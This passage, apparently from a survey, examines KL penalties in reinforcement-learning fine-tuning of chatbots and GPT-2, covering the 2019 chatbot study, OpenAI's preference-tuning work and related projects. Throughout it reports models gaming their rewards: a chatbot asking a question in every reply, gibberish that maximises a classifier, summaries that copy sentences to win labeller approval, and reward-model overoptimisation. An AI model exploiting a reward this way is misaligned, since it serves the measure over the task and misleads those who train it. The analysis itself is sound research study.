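An extension in the 2019 paper partly closes this gap by replacing the single prior with a weighted average of the next-token probabilities of several chatbots that had generated the data. The weights can reflect each chatbot's quality or its share of the recordings. The average is closer to the distribution the data came from and constrains the policy less. If four chatbots have equal weight, a policy that copies any one of them diverges from the average by at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, per token. The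 version published at the end of 2020 omits the averaged prior.

### Dropout and batch-constrained Q-learning

The researchers used dropout as a second defence against overestimation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. When the same input is run through the network several times with different units off, the spread of the outputs shows roughly how uncertain the estimate is. Way Off-Policy runs the target network five times with dropout on and uses the lowest of the five estimates.

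Suppose the estimates for a familiar token average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and those for an unfamiliar token average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five estimates is about 1.9 for the familiar token and 1.3 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar token now ranks higher. Jaques and colleagues presented taking the lowest estimate as a more efficient alternative to training two separate Q-networks.

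For comparison, they adapted batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a remedy Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed for robots. The original method trains a model of the recorded actions, samples several candidates from it, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The chatbot version samples candidate tokens from the pretrained chatbot and skips the adjustment, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly.

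This resembles reranking a frozen captioner's sentences in the picture games, but it happens at every token, which makes mistakes much more likely. Suppose a bad token always has a 1 per cent probability under the prior, and the Q-network overestimates its value. The prior alone would produce the token at least once in 26 per cent of 30-token replies. With ten candidates per position, the method picks the bad token whenever it is among them, so the token appears in about 95 per cent of such replies.

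### Rewards from users' reactions

Sequence Tutor's rewards came from a textbook. For conversation, Jaques and colleagues looked in users' messages for signs of enjoyment. Users could also vote each reply up or down, but few voted often enough to provide a good training signal.

The conversations came from a website the team had built for an earlier project, *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019). Its chatbots were recurrent networks pretrained on film dialogue or on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. Most of the rewards were measures from the same project:

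- Sentiment. A network trained on Twitter predicts which of 64 emojis would suit the user's message, and a weighted sum turns the prediction into a score. A separate reward is high if the user's mood improves during the conversation.
- Laughter, counted as occurrences of strings such as "ha".
- Engagement, measured by the number of words in the user's message and the length of the conversation.
- Similarity in meaning between the user's message and the chatbot's reply.
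- Questions. A reply earns 0.5 for a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark.

With offline learning, a researcher can invent a reward after the conversations have ended, compute it from the transcripts and train a new chatbot on the same data. The team used this method to train separate chatbots on single rewards and on a combination of rewards.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues advised caution about using such measures as training targets. They thought a mix of conflicting measures would be harder to exploit than a single one, and suggested scoring conversations with a fixed partner instead of letting a chatbot talk to itself. The recorded conversations have independent partners, but the question reward depends only on what the chatbot writes.

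### Ratings with and without the penalty

In the 2019 test, 90 crowd workers chatted with the trained models and gave 718 ratings. They scored each chatbot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether its replies fitted the conversation) and empathy, for a total of 5 to 35. The 2020 study repeated the test with 80 new workers, more data and a simpler chatbot as the prior. Votes and reactions are in standard deviations from the average. "Reactions" combines the rewards that depend on the user's behaviour.

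| Model | Total, 2019 | Votes | Reactions | Total, 2020 | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained prior | 18.59 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning alone | 11.91 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning + dropout | 11.07 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Discrete BCQ | 10.58 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| KL control, Q-learning | 13.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
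| KL control, Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

In 2019 people preferred the chatbots trained with KL control. The two models with the penalty scored 13.98 and 14.67, and the three without it scored between 10.58 and 11.91. The difference is statistically significant (F = 4.781, p < 0.05), and the second study confirmed it with new workers (F = 7.328, p < 0.005). Sequence Tutor's listening test lacked this comparison between training with the penalty and training on the reward alone.

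The printed total of 11.91 for Q-learning alone is probably a mistake, since its five scores add up to 10.92. If the lower figure is correct, dropout raised the total by a trivial amount instead of reducing it. In the second study, dropout raised the total by 0.68, well within the margin of error. According to the text of the 2020 paper, dropout modestly improved fluency, but the paper's table shows fluency falling from 2.85 to 2.15. Neither study offers much evidence that dropout alone helped.

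The ratings don't show that Ψ-learning is better than Q-learning either. Ψ-learning scored slightly higher in 2019 and slightly lower in 2020, and the margins of error overlap both times. In the earlier melody experiments, listeners had no clear preference between the two methods.

The BCQ variant had the lowest fluency score of any model in the first study, 1.87, even though it drew every token from the prior, a fluent model. Jaques and colleagues suggest that its Q-network, which doesn't include the prior, drifts until its estimates for ordinary language become meaningless, and that the variant then chooses almost at random among the candidate tokens. This would also explain its comparatively good diversity score.

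### A question in every reply

The chatbot trained by Q-learning alone, without the penalty, asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit. Its reply to "hey, what's up?" began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and continued in the same way. Its next reply opened with "where did you say to me?", which earns the full question reward because it contains a question word and a question mark.

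The questions are a clear case of exploiting the reward. The length of the replies is harder to explain this way, because none of the rewards is for writing more. A more likely cause is that the network overestimates the value of what might follow. Adding another token then always scores higher than stopping, and the recorded conversations contain no data to correct the error.

A chatbot with KL control answered the same greeting with "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best". The reply is fluent and pleasant but hardly answers the question. Its next reply used the phrase "i'm so excited" twice. The researchers noticed that their tuned chatbots had generally become more polite, cheerful and supportive. The ones they trained to make users laugh were extremely encouraging but didn't tell jokes.

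Rewards based on users' reactions still have side effects of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a language model partly on a prediction of which messages would get a "love" reaction. Users tend to give that reaction when a conversation ends, and the model began to say goodbye more often. "Bye" appeared in 0.72 per cent of messages before the training and in 2.8 per cent after the strongest version of it. Some conversations with that version consisted of little else. Rewards based on music rules or emoji can have such effects even when the rule or emoji isn't wrong. The "love" reaction did mark conversations that people had enjoyed, but because it often came at the end, training on it also rewarded goodbyes.

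### Comparison with the untuned prior

In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that their tuned chatbots drew more positive reactions than the prior but were not rated higher in quality. The ratings they published in 2020 suggest this was an understatement. The prior's ratings totaled 18.59, almost 4 points more than the best tuned chatbot's, and the margins of error don't overlap. The prior also got more upvotes. The tuned chatbots' advantage in reactions was at most 0.08 standard deviations, and Q-learning with dropout did just as well on that measure without a KL penalty.

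In 2019, the KL penalty prevented most of the damage that offline training would otherwise have done to the chatbot, but the trained chatbot was no better than the original. The paper's main comparison doesn't show this because it covers only the trained models.

The 2020 study addressed several weaknesses of the first. It had 46,061 exchanges, of which 45,179 remained after the researchers removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid input. They computed 30 possible rewards and checked which were higher for upvoted replies and lower for downvoted ones. They dropped conversation length, which failed this test. The eight remaining rewards included users' sentiment and laughter, and two new rewards for avoiding repetition. The main table now included the untuned prior.

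The reactions improved this time. Ψ-learning with KL control scored 0.25 and the prior −0.04, so the chatbots became better at getting people to write cheerful messages. But their ratings were again about 4 points below the prior's, and users gave them fewer upvotes.

The largest loss was in diversity, where the prior scored 4.05 and the two chatbots with KL control scored 2.65 and 2.30. In the transcripts, these chatbots repeated themselves more than the prior did, even though rewards for avoiding repetition made up 30 per cent of their combined reward. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the data set was too small, so the models settled on the few kinds of conversation in it that had earned high rewards.

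The discount factor may have contributed. With a γ of 0.5, a reward at the end of a reply carries less than a thousandth of its full weight for a token ten positions earlier. The user's reaction therefore mostly affects the last few words of a reply and has little effect on its topic.

In the 2020 study, all eight chatbots trained on a single reward had higher total scores than the chatbot trained with the same method on the combination, with scores from 12.05 to 15.48 against 11.30. The best came within the margin of error of the prior, but it was trained only to avoid repetition, a reward that requires no human reaction. The chatbot trained on users' votes scored 14.53 and got no more upvotes than the others.

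Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards don't cover everything that makes a conversation good. They still recommend the method for giving a chatbot a particular trait, such as politeness, if its owner will accept somewhat worse conversation. The results support this claim, which is narrower than a claim to learn human preferences. For example, a chatbot rewarded for positive language used more of it than one whose ordinary training had included a task of predicting sentiment.

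### Tests on games and simulated robots

The chatbot ratings can't separate the penalty's effect on overestimation from its effect on the quality of the English, because avoiding untested tokens improves both. Games and control tasks isolate the effect on overestimation, because an unusual move in them does harm only if it loses points.

The 2020 version reports such tests on two small problems. In CartPole, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. When the data came only from a fully trained controller, plain Q-learning failed because it had too few bad moves to learn from. Way Off-Policy did better than Q-learning, imitation and the BCQ variant on all four kinds of data tested. In these tests, the researchers gave the log-prior part of the penalty five times the weight of the entropy part, so the term was not exactly a KL penalty.

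KL control did less well in an independent test on nine Atari games. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) recorded 10 million moves by a partly trained player and trained several methods on them. KL control often started strongly, then collapsed as its value estimates fell without limit. It performed well in Enduro and Seaquest, where the estimates stayed stable.

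The estimates came out too low, although the method was designed to keep them from becoming too high. One possible cause is the rule of taking the lowest of five dropout estimates, which lowers the target a little at each update. This bias accumulates in the same way as overestimation. With the chatbots' discount factor of 0.5, the accumulated bias is no larger than the bias of a single step, but with the Atari test's 0.99 it can reach 99 times that size.

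Fujimoto and colleagues call the chatbot study's variant of BCQ naive, although the 2020 chatbot paper thanks Fujimoto for approving it. Their own new discrete version considers only actions at least 30 per cent as probable as the most probable one, instead of sampling candidates. This excludes the rare bad token that sampling lets through. The new version beat every other method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the player that had produced the data, once that player stopped making random moves.

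Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) found the reverse on simulated robots. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they compared ways of keeping a policy near the recorded behaviour, and a KL penalty built into the value estimates clearly beat the original BCQ. They had searched for the best learning rate and penalty strength for each task. Fujimoto and colleagues did little tuning, and they acknowledge that more might have kept KL control stable in the Atari games.

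## OpenAI's 2019 fine-tuning of GPT-2 from human preferences

The 2019 chatbot study drew its rewards from laughter, predicted emoji and question marks because few users voted on the replies. In September 2019, OpenAI instead paid people to compare short texts, trained a network to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward for fine-tuning GPT-2. The researchers subtracted from this reward a penalty for KL divergence from the pretrained model, and credited the penalty to Jaques and colleagues. They took their method of learning the reward from a 2017 study that used games and simulated robots and had no KL penalty.

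### Rewards learned from video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily express as a formula, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned to predict these choices using the formula

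P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the first total is higher by 1, the predicted probability is 73 per cent. The agent trained on the predicted reward while people went on comparing clips of its latest behaviour.

Simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

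The agents started from random weights, so they had no pretrained behaviour to preserve, and the paper describes no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Christiano and colleagues trained the robots with TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change in each update but not over the whole of training, and added a small entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reported that an agent could exploit a learned reward. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early play and had captured only part of the goal. The researchers addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons during training. A KL penalty towards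 the starting policy would not have helped, because that policy moved at random.

### From comparisons to a fine-tuned GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three of them had worked on the 2017 study. Two of their four tasks were to continue a book excerpt, one in a positive and happy way and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which is named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that introduces a summary on Reddit.

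Training had up to four steps:

1. The pretrained prior writes four outputs for each prompt, and a paid labeller picks the best.
2. A reward model learns to predict the labellers' choices. It starts as a copy of the prior, with a new final layer that produces a single score.
3. The policy starts as another copy of the prior and trains on two million of its own outputs, using the score minus a KL penalty as the reward.
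4. In online runs, labellers also compare outputs from the changing policy, and the researchers retrain the reward model 19 times. Offline runs skip this step.

The reward model's loss extends the 2017 formula to four options. If the labeller picks output b, the loss is

−log [ exp(r(y_b)) / Σ exp(r(yᵢ)) ]

with the sum running over all four outputs. An output that scores 1 against three that score 0 has a predicted probability of 48 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues then rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the prior's outputs.

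The policy's reward for an output y is

R(y) = r(y) − β · log [ π(y) / p(y) ]

where p is the prior, which the paper writes as ρ. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is β times KL(π‖p), the same order of arguments as in KL control. The rescaling gives β a concrete meaning. At β = 0.1, one standard deviation of reward offsets 10 nats of divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues write that they follow both the 2017 and the 2019 work of Jaques and colleagues in using a KL constraint to keep the policy close to the model it started from. They replaced the earlier Q-learning and Ψ-learning algorithms with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that, like TRPO, discourages large changes in a single update. They also set the discount factor to 1, whereas Jaques and colleagues had used 0.5. With no discounting, the best policy is exactly the whole-sequence optimum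 π*.

The prior was a modified version of GPT-2. For the two continuation tasks, the researchers first trained it further on BookCorpus, the collection of books that supplied the excerpts. For all four tasks, they also lowered its temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable and rare tokens rarer. A token that was 100 times as probable as another becomes about 720 times as probable at 0.7, the temperature they used for the continuations and the Reddit summaries, and 10,000 times as probable at 0.5, which they used for news summaries. The penalty is computed from this sharpened model, so it is heavier for unusual words than a penalty based on the original GPT-2 would be.

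Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the prior, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary:

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here e is the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the raw error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2 and β rises by 2 per cent. At that rate β doubles in 35 updates. The penalty then works more like a limit on total KL, and the policy diverges from the original model wherever doing so increases reward the most.

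### Three purposes for one term

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and it is part of the task definition in the continuation tasks. They asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

The clearest evidence comes from a mock task with an automatic reward. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored each 24-token continuation by its log odds of being positive, so a score of 0 means even odds. The researchers trained two policies without a KL penalty, one on this score alone and the other on the score plus an entropy bonus. Each reached an average score of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97 per cent chance of a positive review under the classifier.

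Both policies wrote gibberish. The paper shows six continuations from the policy trained on the score alone, two for each of three prompts. All six are the same string, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly", so the policy had collapsed onto one output that ignored the prompt. The six continuations from the policy trained with the entropy bonus differ, but they mix words such as "initially" and "overwhelmingly" with fragments like "prisingly", and every one contains "Love this ride instantly".

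An entropy bonus treats "prisingly" and "the" alike, as the uniform prior in G-learning would. The researchers set the bonus to reach an entropy of 30 nats, or 1.25 per token, which is roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among three or four tokens at each step. This prevented a complete collapse but did not steer the policy toward English words. They did not test the other half of the KL penalty, the log-prior reward, on its own. In the sulphur experiment with molecules, that half alone had kept strings valid but made them short and simple.

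A rough calculation shows why the full penalty rules out such strings. If the prior gives each of the 24 tokens in a gibberish string a probability of about one in 4,000, a policy that always writes the string has a divergence of about 200 nats from the prior. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 20, far more than the string's score of 8.

The gibberish also illustrates the second purpose, because the classifier had learned from reviews and had no basis for judging such strings. But the classifier was a stand-in for a reward model trained on human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues printed no samples from a policy trained on that kind of reward model without the penalty, so their evidence that the reward model fails far from the prior is indirect.

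In an offline run, the reward model is trained only on the prior's outputs, so its scores should become less reliable as the policy moves away from the prior. In the continuation tasks, where the controller held the divergence to 6 nats for description and 10 for sentiment, offline policies did as well as online ones. In summarisation, labellers preferred the online policy on 64 per cent of Reddit posts (71 per cent according to the paper's introduction) and 65 per cent of news articles. These results fit the idea that a KL penalty can keep the policy where the reward model is reliable on an easy task, while a harder task also needs fresh labels. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that learning a style needs very little data, and they warn that differences between single training runs may be noise.

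### How much reward each nat buys

Because the mock reward is known, the researchers could also compare their policies with the best possible ones. They drew many continuations from the prior and averaged their rewards, weighting each by exp(r/β). This estimates the reward of π*, and repeating it for different values of β traces the highest reward available at each KL divergence from the prior. They did this with a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

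As divergence grew, reward rose and the samples became less natural. The main experiments trained for two million outputs, which left the policies well short of the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. So a given β or divergence does not guarantee the trade-off in the formula for π*, and a policy can diverge in ways that add little reward.

The estimate of the optimum fails at large divergences. As a rule of thumb, reweighting samples from the prior takes about exp(KL) samples, or 22,000 at 10 nats and nearly 500 million at 20. PPO can still work at these divergences because it samples from the current policy as it changes. In the study, rewards kept rising at divergences where computing the optimum would have taken too many samples.

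### Five thousand comparisons for style

In the continuation tasks, labellers preferred the continuations of a model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to those of the untuned model for 88 per cent of excerpts on sentiment and 86 per cent on description. Three labellers judged each of the 1,024 excerpts per task, and the majority decided. Raising the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference.

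The policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons also beat one trained on the review classifier, on 77 per cent of excerpts. Both had a KL penalty, so the difference lies mostly in the reward. One excerpt ends with a woman looking up at a man called Gunnar and calmly standing up. The classifier-trained policy continued it with "I love this. I love this whole room," which is grammatical but sounds like a product review. In the other policy's continuation, a woman thanks Gunnar for being a true friend to her son.

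The evidence for the third purpose, coherence and topicality, comes from samples like these, because no one rated the two qualities separately. In most of the printed samples, the tuned model keeps to the scene. When three visitors reach a police counter, the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them". The prior is conditioned on the excerpt, unlike the language models in the translation game and in Havrylov and Titov's picture game, so the penalty can help keep the text on topic as well as grammatical. It still allows some drift. In a scene about a woman named Ailia who fears that someone is following her, one vivid continuation begins with someone called Kaya crouching in the moonlight, without explaining who Kaya is.

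### Summaries that copied

For summaries, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, and used up to 60,000 comparisons. The next table shows how often labellers preferred the model trained online with all 60,000. The supervised model in the table is GPT-2 trained by maximum likelihood on human summaries.

| Compared with | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
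| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Human reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

One model's summaries beat human-written ones on 96 per cent of posts but lost to the first three sentences of the post. This suspicious result arose because the model had learned to copy. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports how many of each model's sentences were new, and the copying rates below are calculated from those figures. The researchers themselves judged the accuracy of 30 summaries per model and dataset.

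| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, 60,000 comparisons | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Sentences copied from an article are usually true, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined unrelated facts. The instructions told labellers to reject inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and its copied summaries tended to be accurate, so training reinforced the copying.

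The fine-tuned model rarely copied preambles. Its summaries began with the first three words of the text 28 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 78 per cent for news articles, but only 0.2 and 1.4 per cent of the time when the text began with a preamble such as "hello". GPT-2 without fine-tuning hardly ever copied preambles either, so this behaviour may come more from the prior than from the reward.

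Labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, but OpenAI reported that its researchers disagreed. The researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy doesn't explain the labellers' preference. They suspected that labellers who wanted to work fast were choosing whichever summary copied from the original text. On Reddit posts, two labellers picked the same summary out of four 46 per cent of the time, two researchers 61 per cent, and a labeller and a researcher 38 per cent, where chance gives 25. Labellers agreed with one another somewhat more than with the researchers, which would happen if they shared a shortcut, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

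The KL penalty could do little to prevent copying, because copied sentences are ordinary English and GPT-2 already produced some. About 8 per cent of the sentences in its news summaries were copies. If a policy always copies but otherwise keeps GPT-2's relative probabilities, each sentence adds log(1/0.083), or 2.5 nats, to the KL divergence. A three-sentence summary adds 7.5 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.75, less than one standard deviation of the reward. For Reddit, where GPT-2 copied less often but β was smaller, the penalty is about 0.3. A larger β would have slowed the shift to copying, but it would also have preserved GPT-2's tendency to fabricate, since only 6 of 30 GPT-2 summaries were accurate.

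Starting from the supervised model reduced copying much more, to 6 per cent on Reddit and 30 per cent on news. Because this prior rarely copies long passages, copying them incurs a large KL penalty. But labellers preferred the copied summaries, so the better prior led to worse results on human preference, the measure that training was meant to improve.

### A flipped sign

During the project, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. If the whole penalised reward had changed sign, the policy would have been maximising

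−r(y) + β · log [ π(y) / p(y) ]

The second term would then have rewarded it for leaving the prior, and the result would have been incoherent. But, as Ziegler and colleagues explain, the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty and left it working as intended:

−r(y) − β · log [ π(y) / p(y) ]

The optimum of this objective is proportional to p(y) · exp(−r(y)/β), which is the prior reweighted towards whatever the labellers liked least. The instructions for the sentiment task told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its mood was happy. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening of the story was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord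 that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

The incident became a popular story. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, by the online author Writer, attributes it to a single flipped minus sign, but according to the researchers, a single flip would usually have produced gibberish. The penalty still worked, so the policy could produce fluent text that labellers hated. The penalty keeps the output close to natural language whether or not the reward has the right sign.

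### A learned reward without a KL penalty

In the same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, describing a summariser trained with a reward learned from existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Across the rated summaries, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for versions of ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues describe the paper as concurrent work.

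Böhm and colleagues limited drift without a KL penalty, by restricting what reinforcement learning could change. Their first system could only select sentences from the article, so it couldn't produce gibberish however strongly it was optimized for the reward. They also added 0.5 to the reward for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. They chose that amount by inspecting summaries made with different bonuses. Their second system had two parts, one that selected sentences and one that rewrote them. Reinforcement learning trained only the selector, after the rewriter had been trained on human summaries by maximum likelihood. Selection stopped once the summary was 1.2 times as long as the human one.

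Five people rated the first system's summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems trained on ROUGE. Three people compared two versions of the second system on 20 articles, and preferred the one with the learned reward on 75 per cent of them and the one with ROUGE on 15 per cent. Both tests are small, but the second compares a learned reward with ROUGE within the same architecture, which OpenAI's summary experiments did not do.

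This design gives a firmer guarantee than a KL penalty because the selector cannot write its own sentences, however large the reward. But it also preserves the rewriter's mistakes. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather had arrived late for a workout, and the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Reinforcement learning could not correct this error because it did not train the rewriter. The design also suits only tasks where selecting sentences is a reasonable way to produce an answer, so it would not have helped with continuing a story.

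OpenAI's summariser was free to write any text but ended up mostly copying whole sentences from the news article, which Böhm and colleagues' first system does by design. The similarity is not entirely a coincidence, since copied sentences are hard to fault for grammar or accuracy.

### The penalty in OpenAI's 2020 summariser

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the copying mainly on the quality of their data, which the fast pace of online labelling had made hard to check. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with larger models (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters) and collected comparisons in large batches. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. When choosing between two summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers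 agreed with each other (73 per cent).

The penalised reward has the same form as in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues credit it to the 2019 chatbot study. The prior was now a model already trained on human-written Reddit summaries, so the penalty kept the policy close to a competent summariser instead of a general text generator. The researchers wrote that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. They did not list the third purpose from 2019, which was to define part of the task. The penalty was no longer needed for that because labellers now judged the whole summary, including its clarity and accuracy.

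They also found that training could damage the prior in a second way. PPO uses a value network, which predicts the reward still to come and serves as a baseline. In 2019 this network had shared its parameters with the policy, so early in training, updates meant for the value network could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. Using separate networks avoids this damage, which a KL penalty discourages only after it has begun.

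People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 65 per cent even after an adjustment for its longer summaries. Less than half of its text overlapped with word pairs from the post, so wholesale copying did not explain the preference this time.

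Stiennon and colleagues also provided evidence, missing from the 2019 paper, of the limits of a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL coefficient β, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then got worse, although the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

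The most extreme policy they describe moved 250 nats from the prior. In a 48-token summary, this makes the average token about 180 times as probable as under the prior. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but they were oddly worded, and phrases such as "negatively effecting" and "pls halp" recurred across subjects as different as gymnastics and a broken fridge. The policy repeated wording that the reward model scored too highly, much as the mock-sentiment policy had done with "Love this ride instantly".

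The main policies used a β of 0.05 and stayed much closer to the supervised model. The researchers compared them with a simpler method, best-of-N, which draws N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the supervised model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which helps show how far each policy had moved.

| Policy | β | KL from prior (nats) | N with the same KL |
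|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, earlier reward model | 0.10 | 3.8 | about 120 |
| 1.3B, earlier reward model | 0.07 | 9.4 | about 33,000 |
| 1.3B, earlier reward model | 0.05 | 19.0 | about 485 million |
| 1.3B, final reward model | 0.05 | 18.0 | about 180 million |
| 6.7B, final reward model | 0.05 | 14.0 | about 3.3 million |

By the same formula, Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats for sentiment corresponds to the best of about 60,000 continuations.

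Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the divergence fivefold. Theory predicts a fourfold increase if rewards under the prior are normally distributed, because the optimal policy's divergence from the prior is then proportional to 1/β². A small change in β can therefore determine whether a policy stays where its reward model is reliable.

Fresh human feedback on new behaviour, Christiano and colleagues' 2017 remedy, provided protection alongside the KL penalty. It was collected in batches. Labellers had compared summaries from all three policies trained on the earlier reward model, including the one at 19 nats, and the final reward model was trained on those comparisons. Its training data therefore extended well beyond the prior's own outputs.

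The comparison with best-of-N also makes KL divergence harder to use as a measure of harm. When a best-of-N policy and a PPO policy had the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality, even though the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the prior. Some of PPO's divergence evidently neither raised the reward nor made the summaries worse.

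## What the cases share and where they differ

Between 2017 and 2020, at least seven projects trained a generator on a reward while keeping it close to a fixed model of real data. In the table, "starting model" means a frozen copy of the model that training started from.

| Project | Prior | Algorithm | Source of reward | Stated purpose of the prior | Run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Tutor, 2017 | Starting model | Q-, Ψ- and G-learning | Hand-written rules | Keep what the model learned from data; keep outputs varied | Melodies yes, molecules no |
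| REINVENT, 2017 | Starting model | Policy gradient, written as a squared loss | Scoring program | Prevent forgetting and overly simple molecules | Yes |
| Havrylov and Titov, 2017 | Separate language model | Approximate gradient through the words | Listener's choice of picture | Make an invented code resemble English | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, 2019 | Separate language model | REINFORCE | German translation | Keep messages in English | Yes |
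| Chatbot study, 2019 | Starting model | Q- and Ψ-learning on recorded data | Users' reactions | Keep replies fluent; limit overestimation | Yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Starting model | PPO | Model of human choices | Add entropy; keep the reward model valid; keep text coherent | Only with a review classifier as the reward |
| Lazaridou and colleagues, 2020 | Starting model | REINFORCE | Listener's choice of picture | Prevent the loss of English | Yes |

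Lee and colleagues used only the log-prior part of the penalty. REINVENT's loss has no explicit penalty but leads to the same optimum.

None of the seven projects showed people preferring a model trained with the KL penalty to both the original model, before any reinforcement learning, and a model trained on reward alone. Only the chatbot study and Lazaridou and colleagues had people judge models trained both with and without the penalty. Each time, people ranked the original model best, the penalised model second and the reward-only model worst. Listeners preferred Sequence Tutor's melodies to the untuned network's, and OpenAI's labellers preferred the tuned GPT-2 to the untuned one, but neither project had people judge a model trained without the penalty.

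### Starting models and separate language models

A copy of the starting model takes the same input as the policy, unlike the separate language models in the translation and picture games, so it can also penalise fluent sentences that don't fit the input. A policy that starts as a copy of the prior has a divergence of zero, so the penalty has no effect at first and grows as the policy moves away. Havrylov and Titov's speaker instead started from random weights. If it began by choosing evenly among its 10,000 words at each of 14 positions, and the language model gave those words an average log probability of −15, it would start about 80 nats from the prior. The penalty therefore had to move the speaker towards English, while in Sequence Tutor or GPT-2 it only had to slow the loss of what the network had already learned.

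### Splitting the penalty

The KL penalty combines a reward for outputs that are probable under the prior with a bonus for entropy. Several projects tested one part without the other.

An entropy bonus alone did not keep the output in coherent English. OpenAI's run with one produced varied gibberish. Lazaridou and colleagues added an entropy term to all their REINFORCE training, but without a KL penalty their model still produced "camping camping".

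The log-prior term had a larger effect when used alone. It restored much of the grammar in Lee and colleagues' translation game and kept molecules valid in the REINVENT comparison, though the molecules became small and simple.

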